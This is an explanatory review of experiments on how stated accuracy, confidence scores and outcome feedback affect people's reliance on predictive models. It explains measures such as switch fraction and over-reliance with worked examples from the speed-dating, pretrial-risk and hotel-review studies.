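# How stated accuracy, confidence scores and outcome feedback affect people's reliance on predictive models

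## What does it mean to rely on a predictive model by the right amount?

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown outcome from patterns in past data. Courts, banks and city health departments use such models, and usually a person sees the prediction and then makes the decision. At a pretrial hearing in the United States, for example, a judge must either hold an arrested person in jail until trial or release them with an order to return. The judge reads the file and may also see a score from a model that estimates the risk that the defendant, if released, will miss the trial or commit a new crime. Sometimes the score and the judge's own reading of the file support opposite decisions, and the judge must choose which to follow.

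In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked laypeople to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would miss their trial or be arrested again. Participants read short profiles of 40 defendants and, in most conditions, also saw a risk model's score for each one. Green and Chen built the model from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, about 30% of whom had missed their trial, been arrested again, or both. The model resembled those that US courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who kept them, it would give the higher score to the one who broke them about two times in three. A person using such a model has good reason to consider its score but also to overrule it occasionally.

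Three kinds of information could help the reviewer decide when to rely on the model. The first is the model's overall accuracy. *Stated accuracy* is the share of predictions that people are told the model got right on earlier test data, and *observed accuracy* is the share it gets right on the cases they work on themselves. The second is a *confidence score*, the model's own estimate of the probability that a particular prediction is correct. For example, a model that puts the risk of a missed trial at 20% is predicting with 80% confidence that the defendant will turn up. The third is feedback. With *outcome feedback* the reviewer learns the result after each case, and with *summary feedback* she learns only an overall accuracy, hers or the model's, after a block of cases.

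*Reliance* means letting the model's prediction determine one's final answer. It is something people do, unlike *trust*, which is an attitude they report. *Average reliance* is how often a person follows the model across all cases. *Case-level reliance* means following the model more when it is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

### The standard experiment

In most experiments on reliance, the participant studies a case and gives a first answer, then sees the model's prediction, then gives a final answer. This design comes from research on human advice, in which, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice.

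Many later researchers borrowed their version of this sequence from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). Its first experiment had 1,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about forty real speed-dating encounters, including how one of the two people had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater would want to meet again. Participants then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their own.

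When people give a first answer before seeing the prediction, a researcher can attribute a later change to the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 collected a first answer and four showed the prediction from the start. Some of those four were in papers that used both designs.

Asking for a first answer may itself change what people do. Green and Chen tested the full sequence as one of six conditions, and it produced the most accurate predictions, both for defendants and in a parallel task about loan defaults. Having to commit to an answer probably makes people read the case more carefully. A court that prints the score at the top of the file without asking for a first answer could therefore get worse decisions than one would expect from these experiments.

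### Counting reliance

Yin and colleagues defined two measures that recur throughout this research:

- **Agreement fraction** = final answers that match the model's prediction ÷ all cases
- **Switch fraction** = cases where the person first disagreed with the model and then changed to its answer ÷ cases where the person first disagreed

Neither takes account of whether the model was right. For that, researchers split the cases by the correctness of the prediction:

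- **Over-reliance** = wrong predictions the person followed ÷ all wrong predictions
- **Under-reliance** = right predictions the person rejected ÷ all right predictions
- **Error detection** = wrong predictions the person rejected or corrected ÷ all wrong predictions, which is 1 − over-reliance

In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects a wrong prediction is left with the right answer, but when there are three or more possible answers, she can recognize that the prediction is wrong and still choose another wrong answer.

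Two people can switch to a model's answer equally often but differ in how often the switch is correct. In an invented example, a person's first answer differs from the model's in 100 yes-or-no cases. The model is right in 60 of them and the person is right in the other 40. Person A switches in 50 cases picked at random, on average 30 where the model is right and 20 where it is wrong. Person B also switches in 50 cases, but the model is right in 45 of them and wrong in only 5.

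| | Person A | Person B | Always follows | Never follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches where the model is right (60 cases) | 30 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Switches where the model is wrong (40 cases) | 20 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Error detection | 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct final answers | 50 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

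Person A gets 30 answers right by switching to the model's answer and 20 by keeping their original answer, while Person B gets 45 and 35 right in the same two ways. Their switch fractions are identical, so a study that reported only those fractions would show no difference between them.

Urging Person A to rely more on the model, or less, would not help much either. Someone who switches at random in a share *s* of these cases gets 40 + 20*s* correct answers on average. This is highest at 60, when *s* is 1 and the person follows the model every time. To do better, a person has to distinguish the cases where the model is more likely to be right from those where it is less likely, as Person B does.

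Another defect of the agreement fraction is that it counts answers people would have reached without the model. Suppose the 100 disputed cases come from a batch of 300, and in the other 200 the person's first answer matched the model's and did not change. Persons A and B each end with 250 matching answers, an agreement fraction of 83%, but each switched to the model's answer in only 50 cases, one in six. The gap was also clear in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, where the average agreement fractions lay between roughly 0.73 and 0.89, while the switch fractions lay between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

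### The right amount

Researchers typically define *appropriate reliance* as following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition fails to separate two skills: knowing how often the model is right, and using the available information to tell one case from another. The definition also makes the judgment of a person's reliance depend on luck. If a reviewer sensibly follows a prediction that has a 90% chance of being right, she has still over-relied by this definition if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

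Their alternative starts from the cases where person and model disagree. The reliance level is the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the first answer was not:

γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | first answer ≠ model's answer)

The level of reliance is the switch fraction written as a probability. The right level is that of a perfectly rational reviewer who has the same case file, first answer and prediction as the real person, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A real person can fall short of this reviewer in two ways. *Reliance loss* is the payoff lost by following the model too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* is the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases.

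The framework shows how the two people in the example differ. Suppose, generously, that the files contain enough information to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. The rational reviewer would then switch in exactly 60 cases and get all 100 right. If she could switch only 50 times, she would switch only where the model is right and score 90. A and B therefore each lose 10 correct answers by switching too seldom. Switching in the wrong cases loses Person A another 40 and Person B another 10.

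By this measure, even Person A *under*-relies, despite accepting 20 wrong predictions, because over-reliance is treated as a fault in the overall rate of switching. The benchmark also depends on what the files contain. If nothing in them helped identify the model's mistakes, a rational reviewer would follow the model in all 100 cases and be right in 60. A designer therefore can't determine the correct switch fraction without knowing how much a reviewer can tell from the case.

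*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern close to Person A's. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in exactly 75% of cases. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. This second group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). However, the differences in rejecting wrong advice across all four versions of the display could have been due to chance.

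With the richer display, the percentage of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But these numbers are close to what we would expect if people had simply agreed with the system more often, whether its advice was right or wrong. Because the system was right 75% of the time, agreeing with it more often would raise the score, and following all of its advice would have scored 75%.

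### Trust is a poor stand-in

A questionnaire about trust may not show how much each person relies on a model, though it costs less than an experiment. Yin and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from one to ten, and the average ratings rose and fell with stated and observed accuracy much as the switch fractions did. But group averages can move together even if the most trusting individuals are not the ones who rely most. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their use of it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low.

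Some studies find a stronger link. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI system and following its advice, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. But within each of three explanation conditions, the correlation was negative. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's confidence changed how accurate people believed it to be more than it changed whether they followed it.

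Many authors write "trust" when they have measured behaviour. Yin and colleagues call the switch fraction a measure of trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report how often people "trust" a chatbot, meaning the percentage of the time it persuaded them to adopt its answer. Readers therefore have to check what a study measured before relying on its title.

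### Calibrated scores

Of the three kinds of information, only a confidence score can differ between two cases before anyone knows their outcomes, so it seems the natural way to help people decide whether to rely on the model in a particular case. It can do this only if people can take the scores at face value. A score is *calibrated* when predictions scored 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The table compares two imaginary models, with 100 predictions at each score.

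| Confidence score on the screen | Right predictions, calibrated model | Right predictions, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, a reviewer who thinks she has a 70% chance of being right can sensibly defer to the model when its confidence is 80% and keep her own answer when it is 60%. The same rule leads her to give up answers that were more likely to be right than the model's if the model is overconfident. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that the raw scores of machine learning models are often poorly calibrated.

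But calibration alone does not make a score useful. In the earlier batch of 300 cases, the model was right in 60 of the 100 that the reviewer disputed. If it was also right in 180 of the 200 where she agreed with it from the start, it was right in 240 of the 300, or 80%. A score of 80% on every prediction would then be perfectly calibrated over the batch, but it would not help her tell one case from another. It would also overstate the model's accuracy in the disputed cases, where she needs the score and the model is right only 60% of the time.

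### One behaviour, several numbers

Results are harder to compare across studies than their shared experimental design suggests, because the studies report different measures. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted 16 that reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 that reported over-reliance and only 8 that reported under-reliance. Eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so most of the evidence is about people with no special training in the task.

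They also found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, in which reliance is judged only by whether a person's final answer follows a right or a wrong prediction. Ten more took the "appropriateness" view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which also takes into account the person's answer before seeing the prediction. Two studies took the "dominance" view, which concerns technology's influence over its users. The same behavior can get conflicting labels. A person who starts out wrong, sees a right prediction and adopts it shows "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

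*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for two measures of appropriate reliance. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the model's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong. Person A scores 50% on both measures, while Person B scores 75% on the first and 87.5% on the second, a difference that the switch fraction doesn't show.

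When the answer is a number, such as a percentage risk, researchers mostly use the *weight of advice*: the distance a person moved towards the model's estimate, divided by the distance between the first answer and that estimate. Someone who starts at 30%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.)

The worst confusion surrounds over-reliance, because authors divide by different totals. The traditional view counts every wrong prediction that ends up as the final answer, including those the person had shared from the start. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only wrong predictions that the person first disagreed with. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all first disagreements, whoever was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, divides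 by all the occasions on which the humans began with the right answer. Here is what each makes of Persons A and B in the batch of 300:

| Denominator for over-reliance | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong predictions, shared errors included | 40 of 60 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Wrong predictions the person first disagreed with | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| All first disagreements | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
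| All right first answers | 20 of 220 (9%) | 5 of 220 (2%) |

The same behavior by Person A gives an over-reliance rate of 67% or 9%, depending on the formula. *AI, Take the Wheel* reported a rate of 1.7%, well below the double-digit figures common elsewhere, but its denominator includes every case that the humans and the AI both got right, which lowers the rate. Comparisons are much safer between the conditions of a single experiment, where the cases, the model and the formula stay the same.

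## Do people follow a model more when told it is accurate, and does this last once they see it work?

A court or bank that buys a predictive model may know little about its quality except its stated accuracy. That accuracy was measured on test cases, which can differ from the buyer's own, so a model that did well on one county's defendants may do worse on another's. A reviewer who uses the model and learns whether its predictions were right also builds up her own record of its accuracy, based on the kind of cases she reviews but only a small number of them.

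In their three speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues examined how laypeople weigh these two records against each other.

### A figure in the instructions

In the first experiment, all participants worked through the same forty dates in two blocks of twenty and saw the same model predictions. Only the instructions and the pay differed. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The other four groups read that the researchers had tested the model on a large set of speed daters and that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of them. These groups saw their figure again with every prediction. The figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that reached these accuracies on 500 speed daters held back for testing. All four models made the same predictions for the forty dates in the experiment.

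In the first block, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The predictions were identical, so the stated accuracy must have caused the difference. It explained about 6% of the variation in participants' switch fractions (η² = 0.061). That effect is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but most of the variation came from other differences between people.

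Paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. Some participants earned a flat $1.50, while others could also earn ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. These stakes are far smaller than those of a pretrial hearing, and Yin and colleagues caution that people might behave differently when lives depend on the decision.

People who read no figure behaved much like those who read 60% or 70%, apparently because they had guessed that the model's accuracy was modest. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured such guesses directly. Their participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one tells the truth. After choosing the contestant they believed in each transcript, participants saw an AI system's picks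 and could switch to them. The researchers had selected the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five, and they told only some participants this number.

| AI picks that were right | Switched, number withheld | Switched, number given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 22% of transcripts | 14% of transcripts |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 24% | 17% |
| 3 of 5 (60%) | 25% | 23% |

Participants who were not told the accuracy figure expected about three of the five picks to be right, whichever set they had. Learning the figure lowered reliance on the two weaker sets. Reliance on the strongest set also fell slightly, but that could be chance. The effect of an accuracy figure seems to depend on how it compares with what people had already assumed. If so, publishing a 70% figure for a model that users had imagined to be nearly perfect will probably reduce its use.

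The accuracy figure in this experiment was more informative than a developer's test result because it described the same five transcripts that participants were judging. That makes it closer to observed accuracy than to stated accuracy. Participants who knew that the AI had been right on only one of the five had little reason to switch to its answer, since picking among three contestants at random is right a third of the time. They still switched in 14% of transcripts.

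Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, some truthful and some containing lies, and the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector. Participants were told that the detector was either 54% or 89% accurate. They and the detector rated each account on a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth. When the detector rated an account as a lie, participants' ratings averaged 21.8 points closer to "truth" than the detector's if its stated accuracy was 54%, and 17.0 points closer if it was 89%. When the detector rated an account as truthful, their ratings averaged 7.8 and 2.7 points closer to "lie", respectively. In both cases, the higher stated accuracy brought participants about five points closer to the detector's rating, which is a small effect.

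The 89% detector also gave better verdicts, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the stated accuracy from that of any improvement participants might have noticed. But participants never learned whether a verdict was right, and laypeople detect lies at about chance level, so the stated accuracy probably caused most of the difference.

### After twenty cases

Halfway through Yin and colleagues' first experiment, each participant saw their own accuracy and the model's on the first twenty dates. The model's was always 80%. Participants did not learn the outcomes of individual dates before moving on to the other twenty. The researchers randomized which set of twenty came first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of the feedback.

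Stated accuracy still affected how often people switched in the second block, but η² fell from 0.061 to 0.014. Relative to the variation between individuals, the gaps between the groups shrank by about half, less than the fall in η² suggests, because η² is based on squared differences. People told the model was 70% accurate no longer differed reliably from those told 90% or 95%, and most of the remaining difference was between the 60% group and the two highest groups.

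An observed accuracy of 80% is not very far from any of the stated figures. The second experiment, with 757 new participants, tried more extreme results. Each participant read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then learned halfway through that it had scored either 55% or 100% so far. After a score of 100%, people who had read the higher figure still switched more often. After a score of 55%, Yin and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they measured about half the time.

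The third experiment suggests that the stated accuracy still affects switching even after people learn that the model scored only 55%. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and then learned that it had scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first block. In the second block all six groups saw identical predictions, so the researchers could compare them directly. Observed accuracy also had a strong effect on switching, whichever figure people had read.

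Yin and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the stated accuracies, 40 points instead of 30, which makes an effect easier to detect. The choice of 50% may also have mattered, because people who saw that figure learned that the model was no better than random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is a stronger message than "60% accurate".

Rechkemmer and Yin used a similar design in 2022 with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction. Stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and observed accuracy was 55% or 95%. In the second block, the higher observed accuracy raised the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations, and the higher stated accuracy raised it by 0.19. The observed accuracies were 40 points apart and the stated ones only 30, but observed accuracy still had about three times the effect per percentage point. Stated accuracy mattered mainly to people whose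 model had done well in the first block, much as in the second experiment of 2019.

One part of the earlier result did not recur. Among people whose model scored 55% in the first block, stated accuracy had raised the switch fraction by only 0.17 standard deviations even before feedback. Perhaps the confidence scores drew people's attention away from the stated accuracy.

In the first 2019 experiment, reliance rose after the feedback. People who use chatbots may instead rely on them heavily from the start. In a 2026 study, Jones and colleagues gave participants no accuracy figure and found that they relied heavily on a language model's advice in the early questions. A good record did not raise their reliance much further, while a bad record lowered it if they learned the right answers. This fits the game-show result, in that the same record can raise or lower reliance depending on what people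 expected.

A model's accuracy can also change while people are using it. In one test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the researchers lowered the quality of an AI system's advice partway through a series of decisions. People's final choices worsened sharply and then partly recovered, which suggests they adjusted to the weaker advice late and incompletely.

### How far should twenty cases move anyone?

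Twenty cases are a small sample, and a good model can have a poor run. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the probability that it gets exactly *k* of twenty predictions right is

Pr(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of twenty. For a model that is right 90% of the time, adding up the terms from 0 to 16 gives 0.13. About one such model in eight would therefore score 80% or worse on its first twenty cases, and a reviewer who sees that score has little reason to doubt the stated figure. The probability of 11 or fewer right predictions is about 0.00006, or one in 17,000. A reviewer who sees that should suspect that the new cases differ from the test cases.

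The table shows the same calculation for the stated and observed accuracies in the first two experiments. Each probability is the chance of a result at least as far from the stated accuracy as the observed accuracy was, in the same direction.

| | 11 of 20 right (55%) | 16 of 20 right (80%) | 20 of 20 right (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if true accuracy is 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
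| Probability if true accuracy is 90% | 0.00006 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Did stated accuracy still affect switching? | Not detectably | Yes, but less than before | Yes |

If the twenty dates are the same kind of case as the 500 in the test, the reviewer should pool them. A reviewer who read that the model was 90% accurate, or right 450 times out of 500, and then saw it get 16 of the twenty dates right (80%) would arrive at 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. One who had read 60% would arrive at 316 out of 520, or 60.8%. Their beliefs started 30 points apart and should still be almost 29 points apart, so the feedback should hardly have affected the difference in their behaviour.

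Instead, the difference shrank by about half. If switching rises linearly with the accuracy people believe the model has, participants must have given the twenty cases about as much weight as the whole test. They knew the test was large, though not that it contained 500 cases. Rechkemmer and Yin likewise suggest that their participants may have relied too much on a record of only twenty predictions.

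There is a case for giving the test less weight than its size suggests, because accuracy often changes when a model moves to new data. A reviewer can allow for this by treating the test as if it contained only *m* relevant cases:

estimated accuracy = (*m* × stated accuracy + 20 × observed accuracy) ÷ (*m* + 20)

For a stated accuracy of 90%, this gives:

| Weight given to the test (*m*) | Estimate after 16 of 20 right | Estimate after 11 of 20 right |
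|---|---|---|
| 500 cases | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| 100 cases | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 cases | 85.0% | 72.5% |

Setting *m* to 20 makes sense for someone who expects accuracy on new data to typically differ from a stated 90% by six or seven percentage points. A hospital that buys a model developed on another country's patients might well expect that. This setting is harder to justify in the experiment, because the instructions described a test on speed daters and the task was also to make predictions about speed daters.

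With only 11 right predictions out of 20, full pooling no longer makes sense. It still gives an estimate of 88.7%, even though a 90% model would produce this result only once in 17,000 tries. The reviewer would do better to set the test aside and rely on her own record. Her suspicion would have been correct here, because Yin and colleagues had deliberately chosen dates on which the model would score 55%. But her record is still short, and 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

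By this standard, people in the second experiment responded sensibly when the model scored 55%. That score is ordinary for a model that is 60% accurate but almost impossible for one that is 90% accurate, so people should have ended up with similar beliefs whichever figure they had read, and their behaviour did become hard to tell apart. A perfect score is likewise almost impossible for a 60% model, so the two groups should have converged then too, but people who had read 60% still switched less often.

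People may therefore be more ready to disregard a high stated accuracy after seeing a model do badly than a low one after seeing it do well. The evidence for this is weak because the two halves of the experiment used different dates. The third experiment also showed that a high stated accuracy keeps some of its influence after the model does badly. Yin and colleagues worry about accurate models that happen to start badly, and they advise designers to make clear how uncertain an accuracy figure is when it is calculated from a few cases.

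### Is the model better than I am?

To decide whether to follow a model that is 80% accurate, a reviewer also needs to know how accurate she is. If the model gets 16 of 20 dates right and she gets 12, she would do better to follow it every time, unless she can pick out its mistakes.

Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment matched or beat the model in the first block. Nearly everyone else would have scored higher by accepting every prediction.

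Yin and colleagues asked what comparison people had actually made when they changed their reliance after the feedback. They considered three explanations.

| What people might compare | Change in reliance this predicts | What the first experiment showed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy | A fall among people who had read 90% or 95% | Reliance rose in every group |
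| Their own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy | A fall among people who had scored above the stated figure | Reliance rose among those who scored between the stated figure and 80% |
| Their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy | A rise among people who had scored below 80% | Reliance rose |

The agreement fraction rose significantly in all ten groups (five accuracy conditions at two levels of pay), even though the first comparison would have disappointed everyone who had read 90% or 95%, because the model scored only 80%. The switch fraction also rose in all ten groups, but three of the increases could be due to chance. All three were in groups that had read 90% or 95%, so the disappointment may have had some effect.

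To separate the other two explanations, the researchers looked at the 176 people whose own score lay between the model's stated accuracy and its observed 80%. For example, someone who was told the model was 60% accurate and scored 70% themselves had beaten the stated figure but not the observed one. If these people had compared themselves with the stated figure, they would have followed the model less in the second block. Instead, they followed it more on average, with switch fractions rising by 0.11 to 0.23 depending on the group. The increase was statistically significant in the two larger groups.

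The remaining explanation is that people compare their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy, which is also the comparison that would help them most. But the evidence for this is weaker than the process of elimination suggests. The explanation predicted a rise for almost everybody, and everybody in the experiment received feedback, so a general drift towards the model over forty dates would have looked much the same. Drift can't be the full explanation, because in the third experiment people who learned of a higher observed accuracy later switched more often than those who learned of a lower one. Still, Yin and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and it is best read that way.

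They also found an exception in the second experiment. Some people had read that the model was 90% accurate, learned that it had scored 55%, and scored even less themselves. Because the model had outscored them, they should have followed it more in the second block. Their agreement fraction rose by 0.017 and their switch fraction fell by 0.012, but both changes could be due to chance. Yin and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy offset the effect of participants comparing its score with their own. This seems reasonable, because these people had started out following a model they thought was excellent and had just learned that it was little better than a coin toss. Doing slightly worse than the model gave them only a weak reason to follow it even more.

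*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that people compare themselves with the model. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. On easy displays, where many dots moved together, people were right about 95% of the time, and on hard ones they did little better than chance. A computer aid was right 70% of the time on both, and the instructions made this clear. A person would therefore do best to ignore the aid on easy displays and always follow it on hard ones.

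In one experiment, 162 students had to press a key to get the aid's recommendation. They did so on about 8% of easy displays and 30% to 40% of hard ones. The higher figure came from students who had practised on hard displays and learned how badly they did. A single overall accuracy figure can therefore help people decide case by case whether to rely on an aid, if they can tell which cases they find difficult.

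But the students stopped well short of the best strategy. Showing them a summary of their own scores after each block had no overall effect on how often they asked for the aid's help. In a further experiment, the summaries also showed the aid's score, and some students were told that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the aid. Those students asked for help on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for students who weren't told this, but the difference could be due to chance. Some students said they had wanted to compete with the aid.

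The comparison also goes wrong when people misjudge their own ability. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' game-show experiment, participants who saw the best set of AI picks were on average about 60% confident in their own guesses but were right about 37% of the time. The AI's accuracy was also about 60%, so they would have thought they were as accurate as the AI, which may be why learning its accuracy did not lead them to switch more often.

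Loconte and colleagues asked people to rate their own performance against the lie detector's on a scale from one to ten, with ten meaning the person was better. Even people with the 89% detector gave an average rating of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Across both groups, people who rated themselves higher moved further from the detector's verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.34.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose having people make some predictions on their own before using a model, so they can learn how good they are at the task. For this to work, someone must also tell them how many they got right.

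## Does an accuracy figure or a warning help people catch the model's errors?

A reviewer who knows the model's accuracy and her own can work out how often to follow the model. To catch its errors, she must also identify which predictions are wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't help her do this because it is the same for every prediction.

Suppose she reads that a model is right 87% of the time. Before she opens a file, the odds that its prediction is right are 87 to 13. What she finds in the file can then raise or lower those odds:

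odds that this prediction is right = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) × *L*

Here *a* is the stated accuracy, and *L*, the strength of the evidence in the file, is how many times more common such evidence is when the model is right than when it is wrong. The table converts the odds into probabilities for four imaginary files.

| Evidence in the file | Chance the prediction is right, stated accuracy 60% | Chance the prediction is right, stated accuracy 87% |
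|---|---|---|
| Supports the model (*L* = 2) | 75% | 93% |
| None either way (*L* = 1) | 60% | 87% |
| Looks odd (*L* = 1/3) | 33% | 69% |
| Looks very odd (*L* = 1/10) | 13% | 40% |

On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should reject any prediction with less than a 50% chance of being right. She rejects the last two predictions if she believes the 60% figure, but only the last if she believes the 87% figure. The four files rank in the same order in both columns, so the stated accuracy only affects how suspicious a file must look before she overrules the model.

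A high accuracy figure, even a true one, should therefore lead a sensible reviewer to catch fewer errors, because she needs stronger evidence to overrule the model. A low figure or a warning should lead her to catch more errors but also to reject more correct predictions. To catch more errors while rejecting fewer correct predictions, she needs better evidence about individual cases. A general warning can provide that only indirectly, by making her read the files more closely. She can also combine an overall figure with her own sense of which cases are hard, as some students did with the moving dots, but that won't help when she is confidently wrong.

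### A percentage beside each prediction

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fake ones that paid writers had invented. A simple text classifier was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the model's prediction scored 61.9%, and those who also read that the model was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%.

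The gain of 12.7 percentage points came mostly from people accepting more right predictions. Only 13% of the predictions were wrong, so people could have gained that much from error detection alone only by going from catching almost none of the errors to catching almost all of them. Someone who followed right and wrong predictions equally often would score 61.9% by following 66% of them and 74.6% by following 83%. That is the same gain, but the share of errors they caught would fall from 34% to 17%.

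The real participants were a little more discerning. Those who read the 87% figure followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, by a margin too large to be chance. Those who saw the prediction without a figure also leaned that way, but their margin could be chance. Lai and Tan report no test of whether the margin was wider in one group than in the other, so these results don't establish that the figure helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

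Lai and Tan also showed people false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50% with the same predictions. People followed the model slightly less as the figure fell, but even those who saw 50%, which is no better than chance, followed it more than those who saw no figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant the model was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less, and their behaviour became hard to distinguish from that of people who saw no figure.

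Some participants apparently took the mere presence of a percentage as a recommendation. Highlighting random words in the hotel review also made people follow the model more. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people who were told the model was 60% accurate behaved much like those who were given no figure. The wording may explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues told people that the model had been tested and for what share of speed daters it had been correct, while participants in the hotel study saw only a percentage labelled "accuracy".

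### Does it help to understand the percentage?

If people struggle with percentages, a familiar comparison might help. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, with 281 people who approved or rejected ten loan applications. Participants gave a first answer, then saw the system's advice. One group saw only the advice, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure and that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or French trains at arriving on time.

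Neither the figure nor the comparisons made a detectable difference to how much people relied on the system. The bare figure's lack of effect is consistent with the speed-dating result, since 75% is probably close to what people already assume. People who knew the subject of their comparison well reported understanding the system better, but they relied on it no more appropriately. The comparison group got 48% of loans right, compared with 54% for the group given only the advice and 55% for the group given the bare figure. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three comparisons, which again did not improve reliance.

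The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so anyone who accepted all of its advice would have scored 70%. Participants averaged 52%. Their mistakes split almost evenly between following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, or about 2.4 of each per person. They followed about four-fifths of the wrong advice (2.4 of 3 cases) but only about two-thirds of the right advice (4.6 of 7).

People's low accuracy on their own explains this pattern. In a pilot, people without the system were right only 43% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, people who are usually wrong will agree with the system's mistakes more often than with its right answers. Their own reading of the file was therefore worse than chance for finding errors, and no explanation of the 75% figure could fix that.

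He and colleagues suspect that participants followed too little of the correct advice because they overrated their own skill, but they leave this for later research. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the idea in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people pattern puzzles with one panel missing and told them that the AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Participants chose the right panel in 37.0% of puzzles on their own and in 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When the answer came with an explanation, the figure was 48.8%.

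If the AI did as well on these puzzles as it had before, participants achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Their confidence in their first answers averaged 3.66 out of 5, although almost two-thirds of those answers were wrong. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. But every participant saw the 76% accuracy figure, so the experiment can't isolate its effect, and people might have followed the AI even less without it.

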